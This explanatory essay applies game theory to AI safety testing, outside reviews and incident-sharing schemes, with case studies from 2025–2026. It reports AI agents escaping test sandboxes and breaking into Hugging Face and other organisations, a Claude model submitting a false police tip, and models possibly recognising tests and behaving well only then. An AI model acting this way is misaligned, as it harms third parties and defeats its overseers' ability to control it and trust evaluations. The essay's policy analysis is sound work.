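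If developers must publish their test results, a developer that publishes nothing cannot have tested, so customers expect 0.5 from it. Testing would also bring in 0.5 on average but would cost 0.1, so nobody tests. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) identified this reversal in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*.

Less testing isn't necessarily a loss. In this example, each developer nets 0.4 when publishing is voluntary and 0.5 when it is compulsory, and the tests only change prices. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that sellers have too strong an incentive to gather information when disclosure is voluntary, because they can suppress bad news.

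Safety results can also help customers avoid dangers, though. *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) takes this into account and finds that compulsory disclosure is better for risks companies already know about. But companies may investigate more when they are free to keep quiet about what they find, and the extra knowledge can make voluntary disclosure better overall. The choice between the two rules doesn't matter under strict liability, because a company then pays for any harm its product causes, whether or not customers knew about the risk.

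A government could avoid the problem by requiring developers to run the test as well as publish the result. It would then have to specify how thorough the test must be, because otherwise a developer that feared a bad result could run an easy test and truthfully report that it had found nothing.

### Too many tests of safe models

A developer submits its model when a good result would raise its income by more than the test costs. As with the safety seal that developers bought to keep their customers, some of that extra income is income that other developers lose. If testing only moves income between developers, every test is a waste. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) reaches this conclusion and argues against subsidising disclosure in such cases.

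In the earlier example, where developers know their own safety levels, the test costs 0.1 and all customers care about safety, developers earn 0.42 on average, compared with 0.5 if the test did not exist. Every developer with a safety level below 0.6 is worse off, including many that take the test only to avoid being mistaken for the least safe.

Too few developers submit their models if the public gains enough from each test. Suppose the public gains 0.5 × (1 − q) from testing a model with safety level q, because testing a dangerous model prevents more harm than testing a safe one. The test is then worth its cost for any model with a safety level below 0.8. The public would gain 0.425 from testing C's model but only 0.05 from testing A's.

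| Which models the evaluators test | Average net gain per developer, with customers and the public counted |
|---|---|
| Those below 0.8 (the welfare optimum) | 0.16 |
| All of them | 0.15 |
| Volunteers, if all customers care (above 0.2) | 0.08 |
| Volunteers, if a quarter of customers care (above 0.8) | −0.01 |

When testing is voluntary and few customers care, the only developers who volunteer are those whose tests cost more than they are worth. Testing every model comes close to the optimum here, but only because the test costs little. If it cost 0.3, testing every model would lower total welfare by 0.05 per developer.

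### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested those four for sabotage, attempts at self-preservation, excessive agreement with users and willingness to help with misuse. Both companies relaxed some model safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

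Both companies' models showed weaknesses. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and both Claude models matched o3's perfect score in one test of whether a model would reveal a secret password. But they were worse than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. On questions meant to provoke invented answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.

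Anthropic found o3 to be the most robust of OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more readily helped with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned. Anthropic and OpenAI published their findings at the same time.

So two leading developers accepted the risk of bad results and let the public see them. But they gave up little by taking part. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the public interface that paying customers use, so Anthropic could not have hidden much by refusing. The models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay their release. By the time the findings came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and could report that the new model did better in several of the areas where Anthropic had found weaknesses.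 A developer would risk more by submitting an unreleased model that it was counting on.

The results were also hard for customers to use. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from them and said it had not aimed for exact comparisons. For instance, one set of tests replayed conversations that people had devised to trick particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did well, but they might have had other weaknesses that those conversations did not test for.

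OpenAI learned from the exercise, although much of what Anthropic found matched problems OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI valued the less familiar scenarios, such as tests of whistleblowing, and found the evaluations fairly easy to run. A developer gets these benefits regardless of how many customers read the results.

### What METR read and the public could not

METR's reviews of Anthropic went further because they drew on information that the company had not published. In August 2026 Anthropic released a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from its own models, but METR staff read a fuller version. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their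 own.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

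Anthropic could have redacted parts of this review or stopped its publication, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions. But a veto makes such reviews less informative even when it isn't used. If developers can secretly block bad reviews, readers cannot tell a developer that blocked one from a developer that nobody has reviewed, which is the doubt Dye described.

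Anthropic has since given up some of this control. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has, and that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information.

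Anthropic used that right extensively in the next assessment, which looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

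That right removes one doubt about silence, since readers know that evidence exists and that it mattered. They still cannot check whether a missing passage would have helped a competitor, embarrassed Anthropic or done both. The commercial reason is plausible, and keeping such details from rivals might benefit the public if it slows a race. But METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement where other researchers would most want to check it.

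One difference between the two versions did become public. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration of its research below a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above 2 was plausible. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out most of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the discrepancy and reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

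Anthropic had good reason to expect criticism when it widened METR's access. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. When METR (2026) reviewed another report, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it had read five passages that were missing from the public version.

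In the simplest model, a developer that expects bad results stays out. Anthropic may have stayed because it lost few customers over the criticism, because it wanted the findings, or because leaving after a bad review would have looked like an admission. Its behaviour fits all three explanations, and is weak evidence of what developers that have never given outsiders this much access would do.

### A prize for the safer model

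One proposal would pay developers to take part and to do well. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) report that their mechanism raises participation by 15% and spending on safety by 20%, compared with a rule that only sets a minimum standard.

In this auction model, the law requires developers to submit each AI model to a regulator before release. Each developer decides how much to spend on safety, and more spending always produces a safer AI model. The regulator rejects AI models below a minimum safety level, pairs the rest at random and gives the developer of the safer one in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or a faster review. This is an all-pay auction because developers spend the money whether or not they win the premium.

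Let V be what a developer could gain in total, between 0 and 1. A share λ of this, at most half, is the value of the premium, and the rest is the value of being allowed to release the model. Meeting the minimum standard costs p. Without a premium, a developer spends exactly p, and takes part only if (1 − λ)V is greater than p. With one, its best choice is to spend

p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz,

where v = λV is the value it puts on the premium and F(v) is the chance that a random rival values the premium less. Developers that value it more spend more, so F(v) is also the chance of winning. After subtracting its spending, the developer expects to gain

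(1 − λ)V − p + ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz.

The integral is the amount the premium adds to the expected reward for entering. Suppose p is 0.5 and a developer values release at 0.49 and the premium at 0.21. With only the minimum standard, it would lose 0.01 by entering, so it stays out. With the premium, and with values spread evenly as in the paper's first case, it spends about 0.56, has a 58% chance of winning the premium and expects to gain 0.05.

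The 15% comes from a simulation of 100,000 developers that follow these formulas, so it is not evidence of how real companies behave. The improvement is greatest when the minimum standard is moderately expensive to meet and almost disappears when it is very cheap or very expensive.

The simulation also compares an auction that offers a prize with a minimum standard that offers none. With p at 0.5, the formulas imply that about 39% of developers would take part in the auction and 31% under the minimum standard alone. If the regulator instead gave half a premium to every developer that met the standard, it would pay out the same amount per participant and attract about 42%. So the money raises participation and the contest slightly reduces it, though the contest also gives developers a reason to spend more than the minimum.

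In Bornstein and colleagues' model, unlike in a voluntary scheme, a developer that doesn't take part cannot release its AI model. If the developer in the example could release its AI model untested, it would keep its 0.49 without spending anything on the standard. No premium in their model is worth more than 0.5, so with p at 0.5 nobody would pay to compete for one. The 15% therefore cannot be used to estimate how many more developers would volunteer for testing.

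The auction also needs a single safety score that the regulator can measure. Bornstein and colleagues assume that developers and the regulator test on data from the same distribution, and leave the design of a realistic evaluation to future work. They suggest that developers could give the regulator access to the model or its weights, and that audits and the threat of legal action could keep developers honest.

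The testing exercises of 2025 and 2026 did not use an auction, but they show how hard it would be to produce that score. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models did better at following the right instructions and o3 did better at resisting jailbreaks, so which model counted as safer would depend on how the regulator weighted the two. Anthropic also acknowledges, among the limitations of its risk report, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A regulator that paid for high scores could therefore reward models that behave well only during the test.

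## Sharing incident reports: joining, then telling the truth

An evaluator can test any model that a developer hands over, but only the company where an incident happened may know about it. Developers in an incident-sharing scheme therefore decide whether to join and then, each time something goes wrong, whether to tell the others. A scheme that persuades developers to join but not to report will collect very few reports, even if it has many members.

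### A swap among identical members

Suppose a scheme has m identical members, each with one incident a year. A report is worth b to every other member, because it helps them avoid the same failure. The reporting member loses r for each rival it informs, because a rival that avoids the failure competes harder. Each report also carries an exposure cost e, which covers lawsuits, bad press and staff time.

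If everyone reports, each member reads m − 1 reports and informs m − 1 rivals, so it gains

(m − 1)b − (m − 1)r − e = (m − 1)(b − r) − e.

If only members that report incidents may read the others' reports, and the scheme can check what they report, joining is worthwhile for a developer when (m − 1)(b − r) ≥ e. Each report changes the members' total welfare by (m − 1)(b − r) − e, because m − 1 readers gain b each and the reporter loses (m − 1)r + e. So, leaving aside the public's benefit, a developer wants to join exactly when its report is worth making.

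With b = 2, r = 0.5 and e = 4, four members are enough.

| Members | Gain from reporting when all the others report | Gain from silence, if silent members can still read |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 10 |

Having more members helps here, whereas it made free-riding worse in the public-goods examples. Each new member adds another report to read, while the harm each member faces from exposure stays the same.

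But if silent members can still read reports, each member always does better by staying silent. In a group of six, a silent member avoids the full 6.5 cost of a report. If all six stay silent for this reason, each gets nothing instead of 3.5. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, model companies that share security information in this way, as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In their simplest example, a report costs the same however many rivals read it (r = 0), and companies do better when all share than when all stay silent if (m − 1)b exceeds e. They assume that a company loses more from disclosure than it gains in goodwill, so nobody reports if the game is played only once. *Shall we collaborate?* (2016) treats the information received as the main reason to share, and describes earlier work that proposed either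 reciprocity or regulation to limit free-riding.

Reciprocity is weaker if outsiders can read part of what members report. With a spillover rate of s, a non-member gets s(m − 1)b for nothing, so joining pays only when

(m − 1)(b(1 − s) − r) ≥ e.

If a quarter of the benefit spills over, the scheme needs five members instead of four, and if half does, it needs nine. At three quarters, no number of members is enough, because what a member gains by learning from each additional member only just offsets what it loses by informing that member.

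### When members differ

A developer's interest matches the members' total welfare only when the members are alike. Suppose a group has five ordinary members and one unusual one.

| The sixth developer | Its gain from joining and reporting everything | What its reports add to the members' total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Has two incidents a year | −3 | 7 |
| Learns half as much from others (b = 1) | −1.5 | 3.5 |
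| Has more to lose (e = 10) | −2.5 | −2.5 |

A developer with two incidents takes on the burden of two reports but still receives only five. It would stay out, although its reports would be worth more to the group than anyone else's. In a group of six, a developer prefers to stay out once it has more than about 1.5 times as many incidents as the others have on average. This threshold is only 1.09 in a group of four but approaches 4 in a very large group. A small group of leading developers could therefore lose the member with the most AI agents in use, because more agents have more accidents.

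The other five could pay this developer 3 to join and still be better off. However, paying members for each report gives them a reason to report trivial incidents and less reason to prevent real ones.

The developer furthest ahead could well learn less from the others, since its models are likely to run into new kinds of failure first.

The developer with more to lose refuses to report, but its report would cost more than it is worth to the six developers, so they lose nothing overall without it. Excluding this developer from the scheme does cause a loss, because reading the other five reports would be worth 10 to it and would cost the reporters only 2.5. The scheme could let it pay a fee instead of reporting. The fee would have to exceed 6.5, or ordinary members would rather pay than report, and it would have to be less than 10 for this developer to gain from joining. But if the public would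 gain more than 2.5 from this developer's report, total welfare including the public's gain would be higher if it reported.

Reports can also overlap. In a second example from Naghizadeh and Liu, developers learn less from each additional report than from the one before. Full sharing can then be better for everyone than no sharing, but still be more than the group needs. Suppose all six developers have had the same failure. The others learn almost everything from the first report, and each later one costs 6.5 and adds little. One report would be enough, but every developer would prefer that someone else write it.

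### When a report helps a rival

In the cases discussed so far, informing a rival has always harmed the reporter in some way. In the 1980s, economists studying competing firms found that it can also benefit the reporter, depending on how the firms compete.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Its price equals the strength of demand minus the firms' total output. The strength of demand is equally likely to be 9 or 15, and only the first firm will find out which. Before it finds out, it must decide whether to share the information with the second firm. If it doesn't share, the second firm always produces 4, and the first produces 2.5 when demand is weak and 5.5 when it is strong. If it shares, each firm produces 3 when demand is weak and 5 when it is strong.

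Suppose instead that the products differ a little and the firms set prices. Each firm's sales equal *a*, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price.

| How the firms compete | First firm's average profit if it keeps the secret | If it shares |
|---|---|---|
| They choose how much to produce | 18.25 | 17 |
| They choose their prices | 33.1 | 34 |

When firms compete by choosing quantities, a rival that learns demand is strong produces more, which pushes the price down. When they compete by choosing prices, the rival raises its price, which sends customers to the firm that shared the information. Xavier Vives proved in 1984 that two firms uncertain about demand would conceal what they know in the first case and share it in the second. Esther Gal-Or found in 1985 that any number of firms choosing quantities would conceal what they knew about demand. She showed a year later that the pattern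 reverses when each firm is uncertain about its own costs instead. Michael Raith brought such models into a single framework in 1996 and traced their conflicting results to these differences in what firms know and how they compete.

The result for prices also shows that firms' willingness to share information does not prove that sharing is good for anyone else. When demand is strong and both firms know it, customers pay more.

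A rival can learn from an incident report how to avoid a failure, not how much customers will buy, so studies of shared security information are closer to the AI case. Naghizadeh and Liu summarise two of them. In the 2003 model by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, a company uses what it learns from its partner in place of some of its own spending on security. Compulsory sharing can then raise total welfare even though companies spend less, but they won't share voluntarily without a further incentive, such as charging each company for the other's losses. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose assumed in 2005 that sharing complements a company's own spending, because customers trust a company they see taking security seriously. If that trust brings in enough business, one company's sharing encourages the other to share more.

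For AI developers, r could be positive or negative. A developer gains customers when a rival has an embarrassing accident, which gives it a reason to keep the remedy to itself. But an accident can also frighten customers away from the whole industry. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, said understanding the Hugging Face intrusion was existential to the industry's success.

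Suppose each rival's accident damages the whole industry so much that preventing one is worth 0.5 to the reporter, so r is −0.5. Three members are then enough to make the swap worthwhile. With nine or more, a developer would report even if silent members could read everything, because protecting eight rivals makes up for the 4 it loses through exposure. Nobody has measured r for AI developers, but it is probably lower for failures that make headlines, such as an AI agent breaking into another company, than for ones that only slow down a product.

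### Incidents that nobody else can see

The scheme can limit access to members that report incidents, but this works only if its operators know which members had incidents to report. A member that reports nothing may have hidden an incident or had none. Shutting out all such members would punish safe developers, while assuming they had nothing to report would let developers hide incidents without penalty.

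Naghizadeh and Liu look for a solution in companies' repeated dealings with each other. They accept that nobody can check reports perfectly and consider two imperfect sources of evidence. One is a rating of each company's reports, which all members can see. The other is a platform where members tell each other whether they think the rest are keeping to the agreement. In both cases they apply a folk theorem, which shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation by making future treatment depend on past behaviour.

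The less often the scheme catches members hiding incidents, the more patient they must be to report honestly. Suppose the group of six permanently expels any member it catches and never expels an honest one. Hiding one incident saves 6.5 now but risks losing a gain of 3.5 in every later year. If the scheme catches every hidden incident, honesty is worthwhile for a developer that values a gain next year at 65% or more of the same gain today. This threshold rises to 79% if the scheme catches half of hidden incidents, and to 95% if it catches one in ten.

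AI developers may not be that patient. A company that expects to be far ahead of its rivals or out of business within two years has little to fear from expulsion. The folk theorem also shows only that cooperation is possible. A scheme in which nobody reports is just as stable, since no member gains by being the only one to report.

A developer may also not know about all its own incidents. If it must report whatever it finds, it saves 6.5 for each incident it misses, plus the cost of looking. A duty to report can therefore give developers a reason not to look, as a duty to publish test results can. A scheme could require members to search their records at regular intervals, and audit the searches as well as the reports.

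### A fine that keeps honest members

A larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but it also makes joining riskier. Suppose the scheme fines a member that hides an incident with probability p, and wrongly fines an honest one with probability f. With six members and a fine of F, an honest member expects 3.5 − fF and one that hides its incident expects 10 − pF. Honesty beats hiding, and joining beats staying out, when

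6.5 / (p − f) ≤ F ≤ 3.5 / f.

If the scheme catches half of the members that hide incidents and wrongly fines 5% of honest ones, any fine between about 14.4 and 70 will deter hiding and keep honest members. If it catches only a tenth, the fine must be at least 130 to deter hiding but at most 70 to keep honest members, so no fine works. For any fine to work, this scheme must be at least about 2.9 times as likely to fine a member that hides an incident as an honest one.

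An author with no formal training in game theory posted a similar model to an online forum in August 2026 as a simple illustration with invented numbers. In its main example, membership is worth 0.48 and following the rules costs 0.20. A member that secretly breaks the rules avoids that cost and gains another 0.35, but spends 0.10 hiding the violation. The scheme fines half of all violators and 6% of honest members. The fine must then be at least 0.45/0.44, or about 1.02, to deter cheating, and at most 0.28/0.06, or about 4.67, so that honest developers still join.

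In that model, membership becomes more valuable as the scheme covers more of the industry. With a fine of 1.46, honest developers join only if the scheme covers more than 36% of the relevant AI capacity. The numbers are illustrative, but the algebra shows why investigators may matter more than the size of the fine. Better detection lowers the minimum fine without changing the maximum, and reducing mistaken fines lowers the minimum and raises the maximum.

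A voluntary scheme also has to collect its fines. A member facing a large fine could resign instead of paying, so the scheme might need a deposit from each developer when it joins. A cautious developer would count the deposit as another cost of joining.

### Rewards for joining and for keeping a promise

Two models of how cooperation evolves deal with whom to punish and what to reward. In both, players copy strategies that have done well for others.

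*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers racing for a large prize. An unsafe developer saves the cost of precautions and moves s times as fast as a safe one, but it may lose everything in a disaster. In a short race, the developers are collectively better off being safe once the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, but on their own they tend to become safe only when it exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, developers tend to be unsafe when the risk is between 33% and 78%, even though they would collectively be better off being safe.

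Punishing every unsafe developer can help in that range, but it also discourages risk-taking when the risk is below 33%, where it is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to promise to be safe. The promise binds only if both make it, and only a developer that breaks it faces punishment, which slows its work. At low risk, most developers then decline to promise and race openly. At intermediate risk, the most common strategy is to promise, keep the promise and punish a partner that doesn't. At high risk, most are safe without an agreement. The results are similar whether the other developer or an outside institution does the punishing. But when punishment harms the punisher nearly as much as the offender, some developers make the promise intending to break it.

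An incident-sharing scheme could follow the same principle by penalising members that hide incidents but not developers that never joined. Developers that stayed out would still be at a disadvantage, because members would share incident reports only with each other. In the model, however, a disaster destroys the unsafe developer's own winnings and harms nobody else. Including harm to the public would shrink the range in which risk-taking counts as beneficial.

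Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, asks how an institution should divide a fixed budget between attracting members to an agreement and getting them to keep it. Two players can agree to cooperate. Cooperating costs a player c and benefits the other player. The institution has a budget of u per player. It spends a share α on rewarding anyone willing to join, even if the other player refuses, and the rest on rewarding members that keep the agreement or punishing those that break it.

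If nobody has joined yet, the first player willing to join gains nothing without an entry reward, because it has no partner. With the reward, it gains αu. Once both have joined, a player does better by keeping the agreement only if (1 − α)u is greater than c. With c = 1 and u = 1.5, spending a fifth of the budget on entry leaves 1.2 for compliance, which is enough. Spending two fifths leaves only 0.9, so players would join for the reward and then break the agreement.

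Han finds that setting aside part of the budget for entry can significantly increase cooperation. With a large enough budget, rewarding members that comply also works better than punishing those that don't. The payoffs suggest this is because rewarding honest members makes membership more attractive, whereas fines do not. But an institution must keep paying rewards for as long as members behave well, while a fine that deters everyone costs little beyond detection. An incident-sharing scheme that relied on rewards would therefore need outside funding, as the pivotal mechanism does.

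### Who learned what about the Hugging Face intrusion

After an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, two companies shared incident reports without a scheme to organise it. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company told users what it knew about the damage, advised them to take precautions and said it had informed the police. It did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

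Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts the delay from the start of the intrusion on 11 July. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the intrusion at first, so the delay doesn't show concealment. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events from a talk by OpenAI staff. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. This is OpenAI's account, though Hugging Face took part in the exchange and could have contradicted it.

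| Date in July 2026 | Who learned | What | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The public, including OpenAI | An unknown AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible | Hugging Face |
| 21 | The public, including Anthropic | OpenAI's models had escaped a test | OpenAI |
| 23–24 | Anthropic | Its models had broken into three organisations | Its own records |
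| 27 | Two of those organisations | Someone had broken into their systems | Anthropic |
| 30 | The public | Anthropic had found three incidents | Anthropic |

The report of 21 July was the most useful to another developer. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it prompted the company to search 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found all three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the incidents. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* also reports that OpenAI's incident triggered the review.

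In the model's terms, b was high for Anthropic, and the spillover rate was close to one because anyone could read OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic didn't need to join anything or give anything in return, and it didn't need much detail. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's first account left out how its models had worked together and how its internal controls had failed. Learning that a model had escaped from a test was still enough to prompt Anthropic to check its records. A scheme can limit detailed reports to its members, but it can't restrict a fact like that once it is public.

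Others in the industry did want the details. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the company should share far more so others could learn from the incident. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was by then chief scientist at its rival Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he called for OpenAI to release the details for the industry to study, and for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI promised a technical report and, by the end of July, had arranged for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to assess its models' behaviour and publish their findings.

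### What each company stood to lose

Hugging Face risked its customers' trust by going public before it knew whether the intruder had reached their data. But it had strong reasons to disclose the incident, since its users needed a warning and it was the victim. Disclosure also brought help from OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face the same day and later gave it access to models with fewer restrictions on security work.

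OpenAI had more to lose. Forlini (2026) explains in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that hacking another company is a felony when a person does it, but the law on AI agents is unclear. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors' view of how it handled the incident could affect the price. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cited the incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

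OpenAI also spent 3 million hours of computing time on its investigation, which experts told Forlini was worth between $4 million and $15 million. Some of that probably came out of its existing research budget. Most of the total is better counted as a cost of the incident than of disclosure, since OpenAI would have needed to know what its models had done even if it had told nobody.

By 21 July, OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. Hugging Face had told the police and had just learned who was responsible, so p was close to one. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, though its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm. OpenAI's announcement is therefore weak evidence that developers report incidents they could hide. Its later updates are better evidence.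 On 28 July it disclosed that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests, although many people were already asking what else had happened.

Anthropic's decision is more informative about voluntary reporting. The organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions, so it might have been able to keep quiet. But it told them, published an account and began talks with METR about an outside review with access to all the transcripts. It withheld most of the transcripts from the public to protect the affected organisations. The simple model leaves out the harm that disclosure can do to their privacy, because that harm falls on someone other than the reporter.

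Even so, OpenAI's announcement had probably made disclosure less damaging for Anthropic. Anthropic could present its incidents as part of a wider problem, and it pointed out differences that made them look less serious, such as its models having used an internet connection left open by mistake. Naghizadeh and Liu allow for this in their general model, where the harm from disclosing can depend on how many others disclose. If the first of six developers to report loses 10 from exposure and the rest lose 4 each, the first ends up 2.5 worse off overall and each of the others 3.5 better off. All six then have a reason to wait for another to report first. They could avoid this by publishing together, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their tests of each other's models in 2025.

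More disclosures followed over the summer and autumn. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) includes Anthropic's disclosure that a Claude model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. Outsiders had also started looking for incidents. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. It saw similarities with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt. Searches like this make it riskier for a developer to hide an incident that leaves traces on someone else's systems, but they are much less likely to reveal a failure that stays inside the developer's own systems.

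## Changing what a developer gains by joining or loses by staying out

When A, B and C split the testing bill equally, C loses 1 by joining. A government, an insurer or the industry itself can make up that loss without changing the test or how members share its cost. Aviation, cybersecurity, nuclear power and the chemical industry have all tried ways of doing this.

Suppose the programme is worth only 3 to C because C expects to lose 2 in lawsuits over what the tests reveal. C pays 4 to join and gets nothing by staying out.

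| Instrument | What changes for C | Result if C joins | Result if C stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −1 | 0 |
| Legal protection | Lawsuits cost it 0.5 instead of 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pressure from peers and insurers | Non-members pay 1.5 more for insurance | −1 | −1.5 |
| A badge for members | Customers bring members 1.5 more in profit | 0.5 | 0 |
| A legal requirement | Non-members must spend 1.5 to satisfy the regulator another way | −1 | −1.5 |

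Under each instrument, C is 0.5 better off joining than staying out, so it joins. But more expensive insurance and the legal requirement leave C worse off by 1 than if nobody had proposed the programme.

### Aviation: protection for people who report mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain. Their company warned its own pilots, but the industry had no channel for passing the warning on. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has provided one since the mid-1970s.

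Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use the Aviation Safety Reporting System to report errors and hazards in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, asked NASA to run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system. NASA has no power over anyone's licence, and it removes identifying details before passing reports on.

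The FAA promises not to use a report against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who broke a rule by mistake and reported it within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension. The FAA can still record the violation, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years does not qualify for this exemption.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The system's newsletter, *CALLBACK*, now puts the figure at more than 10,000 a month and the total at over 2.3 million. These numbers show that people are willing to report, but they don't measure whether flying became safer. Some pilots probably report mainly to protect themselves in case the FAA hears of the same mistake, though other people can learn from the report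 whatever the motive.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare reporting systems in nine industries. They attribute the success of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to its confidentiality, its limits on punishment and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

In the incident-sharing model, this kind of protection reduces e, the exposure cost of a report. But ASRS reports come from individuals, not businesses, according to an official statement on omb.report. Pilots mainly fear losing their licences, and the FAA can remove that fear by itself. An AI developer also worries about customers, plaintiffs and rivals, who aren't bound by a regulator's promise.

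The US railway regulator set up a similar system for close calls, and NASA again handles the reports, but workers can use it only if their employer has signed up. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and that some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would follow the airlines' example. AI companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to disclose details of their models and training data. They also have almost no labour unions, whereas airline unions help to run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes. An AI scheme could copy ASRS more closely by taking reports from individual engineers. Their employers would not have to join, but the scheme would need a law to stop employers from punishing engineers for reporting.

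### Cybersecurity: a protected scheme that lost most of its members

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits for sharing signs of an attack or ways to stop one, but it does not excuse poor security. The law also provides antitrust protection, exempts the shared information from public-records requests and restricts how regulators can use it, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*.

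Under this law, the US Department of Homeland Security runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes technical warnings between members' computers. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the department's inspector general, gives the number of members and warnings.

| Year | Members | Members outside the federal government | Warnings shared (millions) |
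|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 219 | 4.4 |
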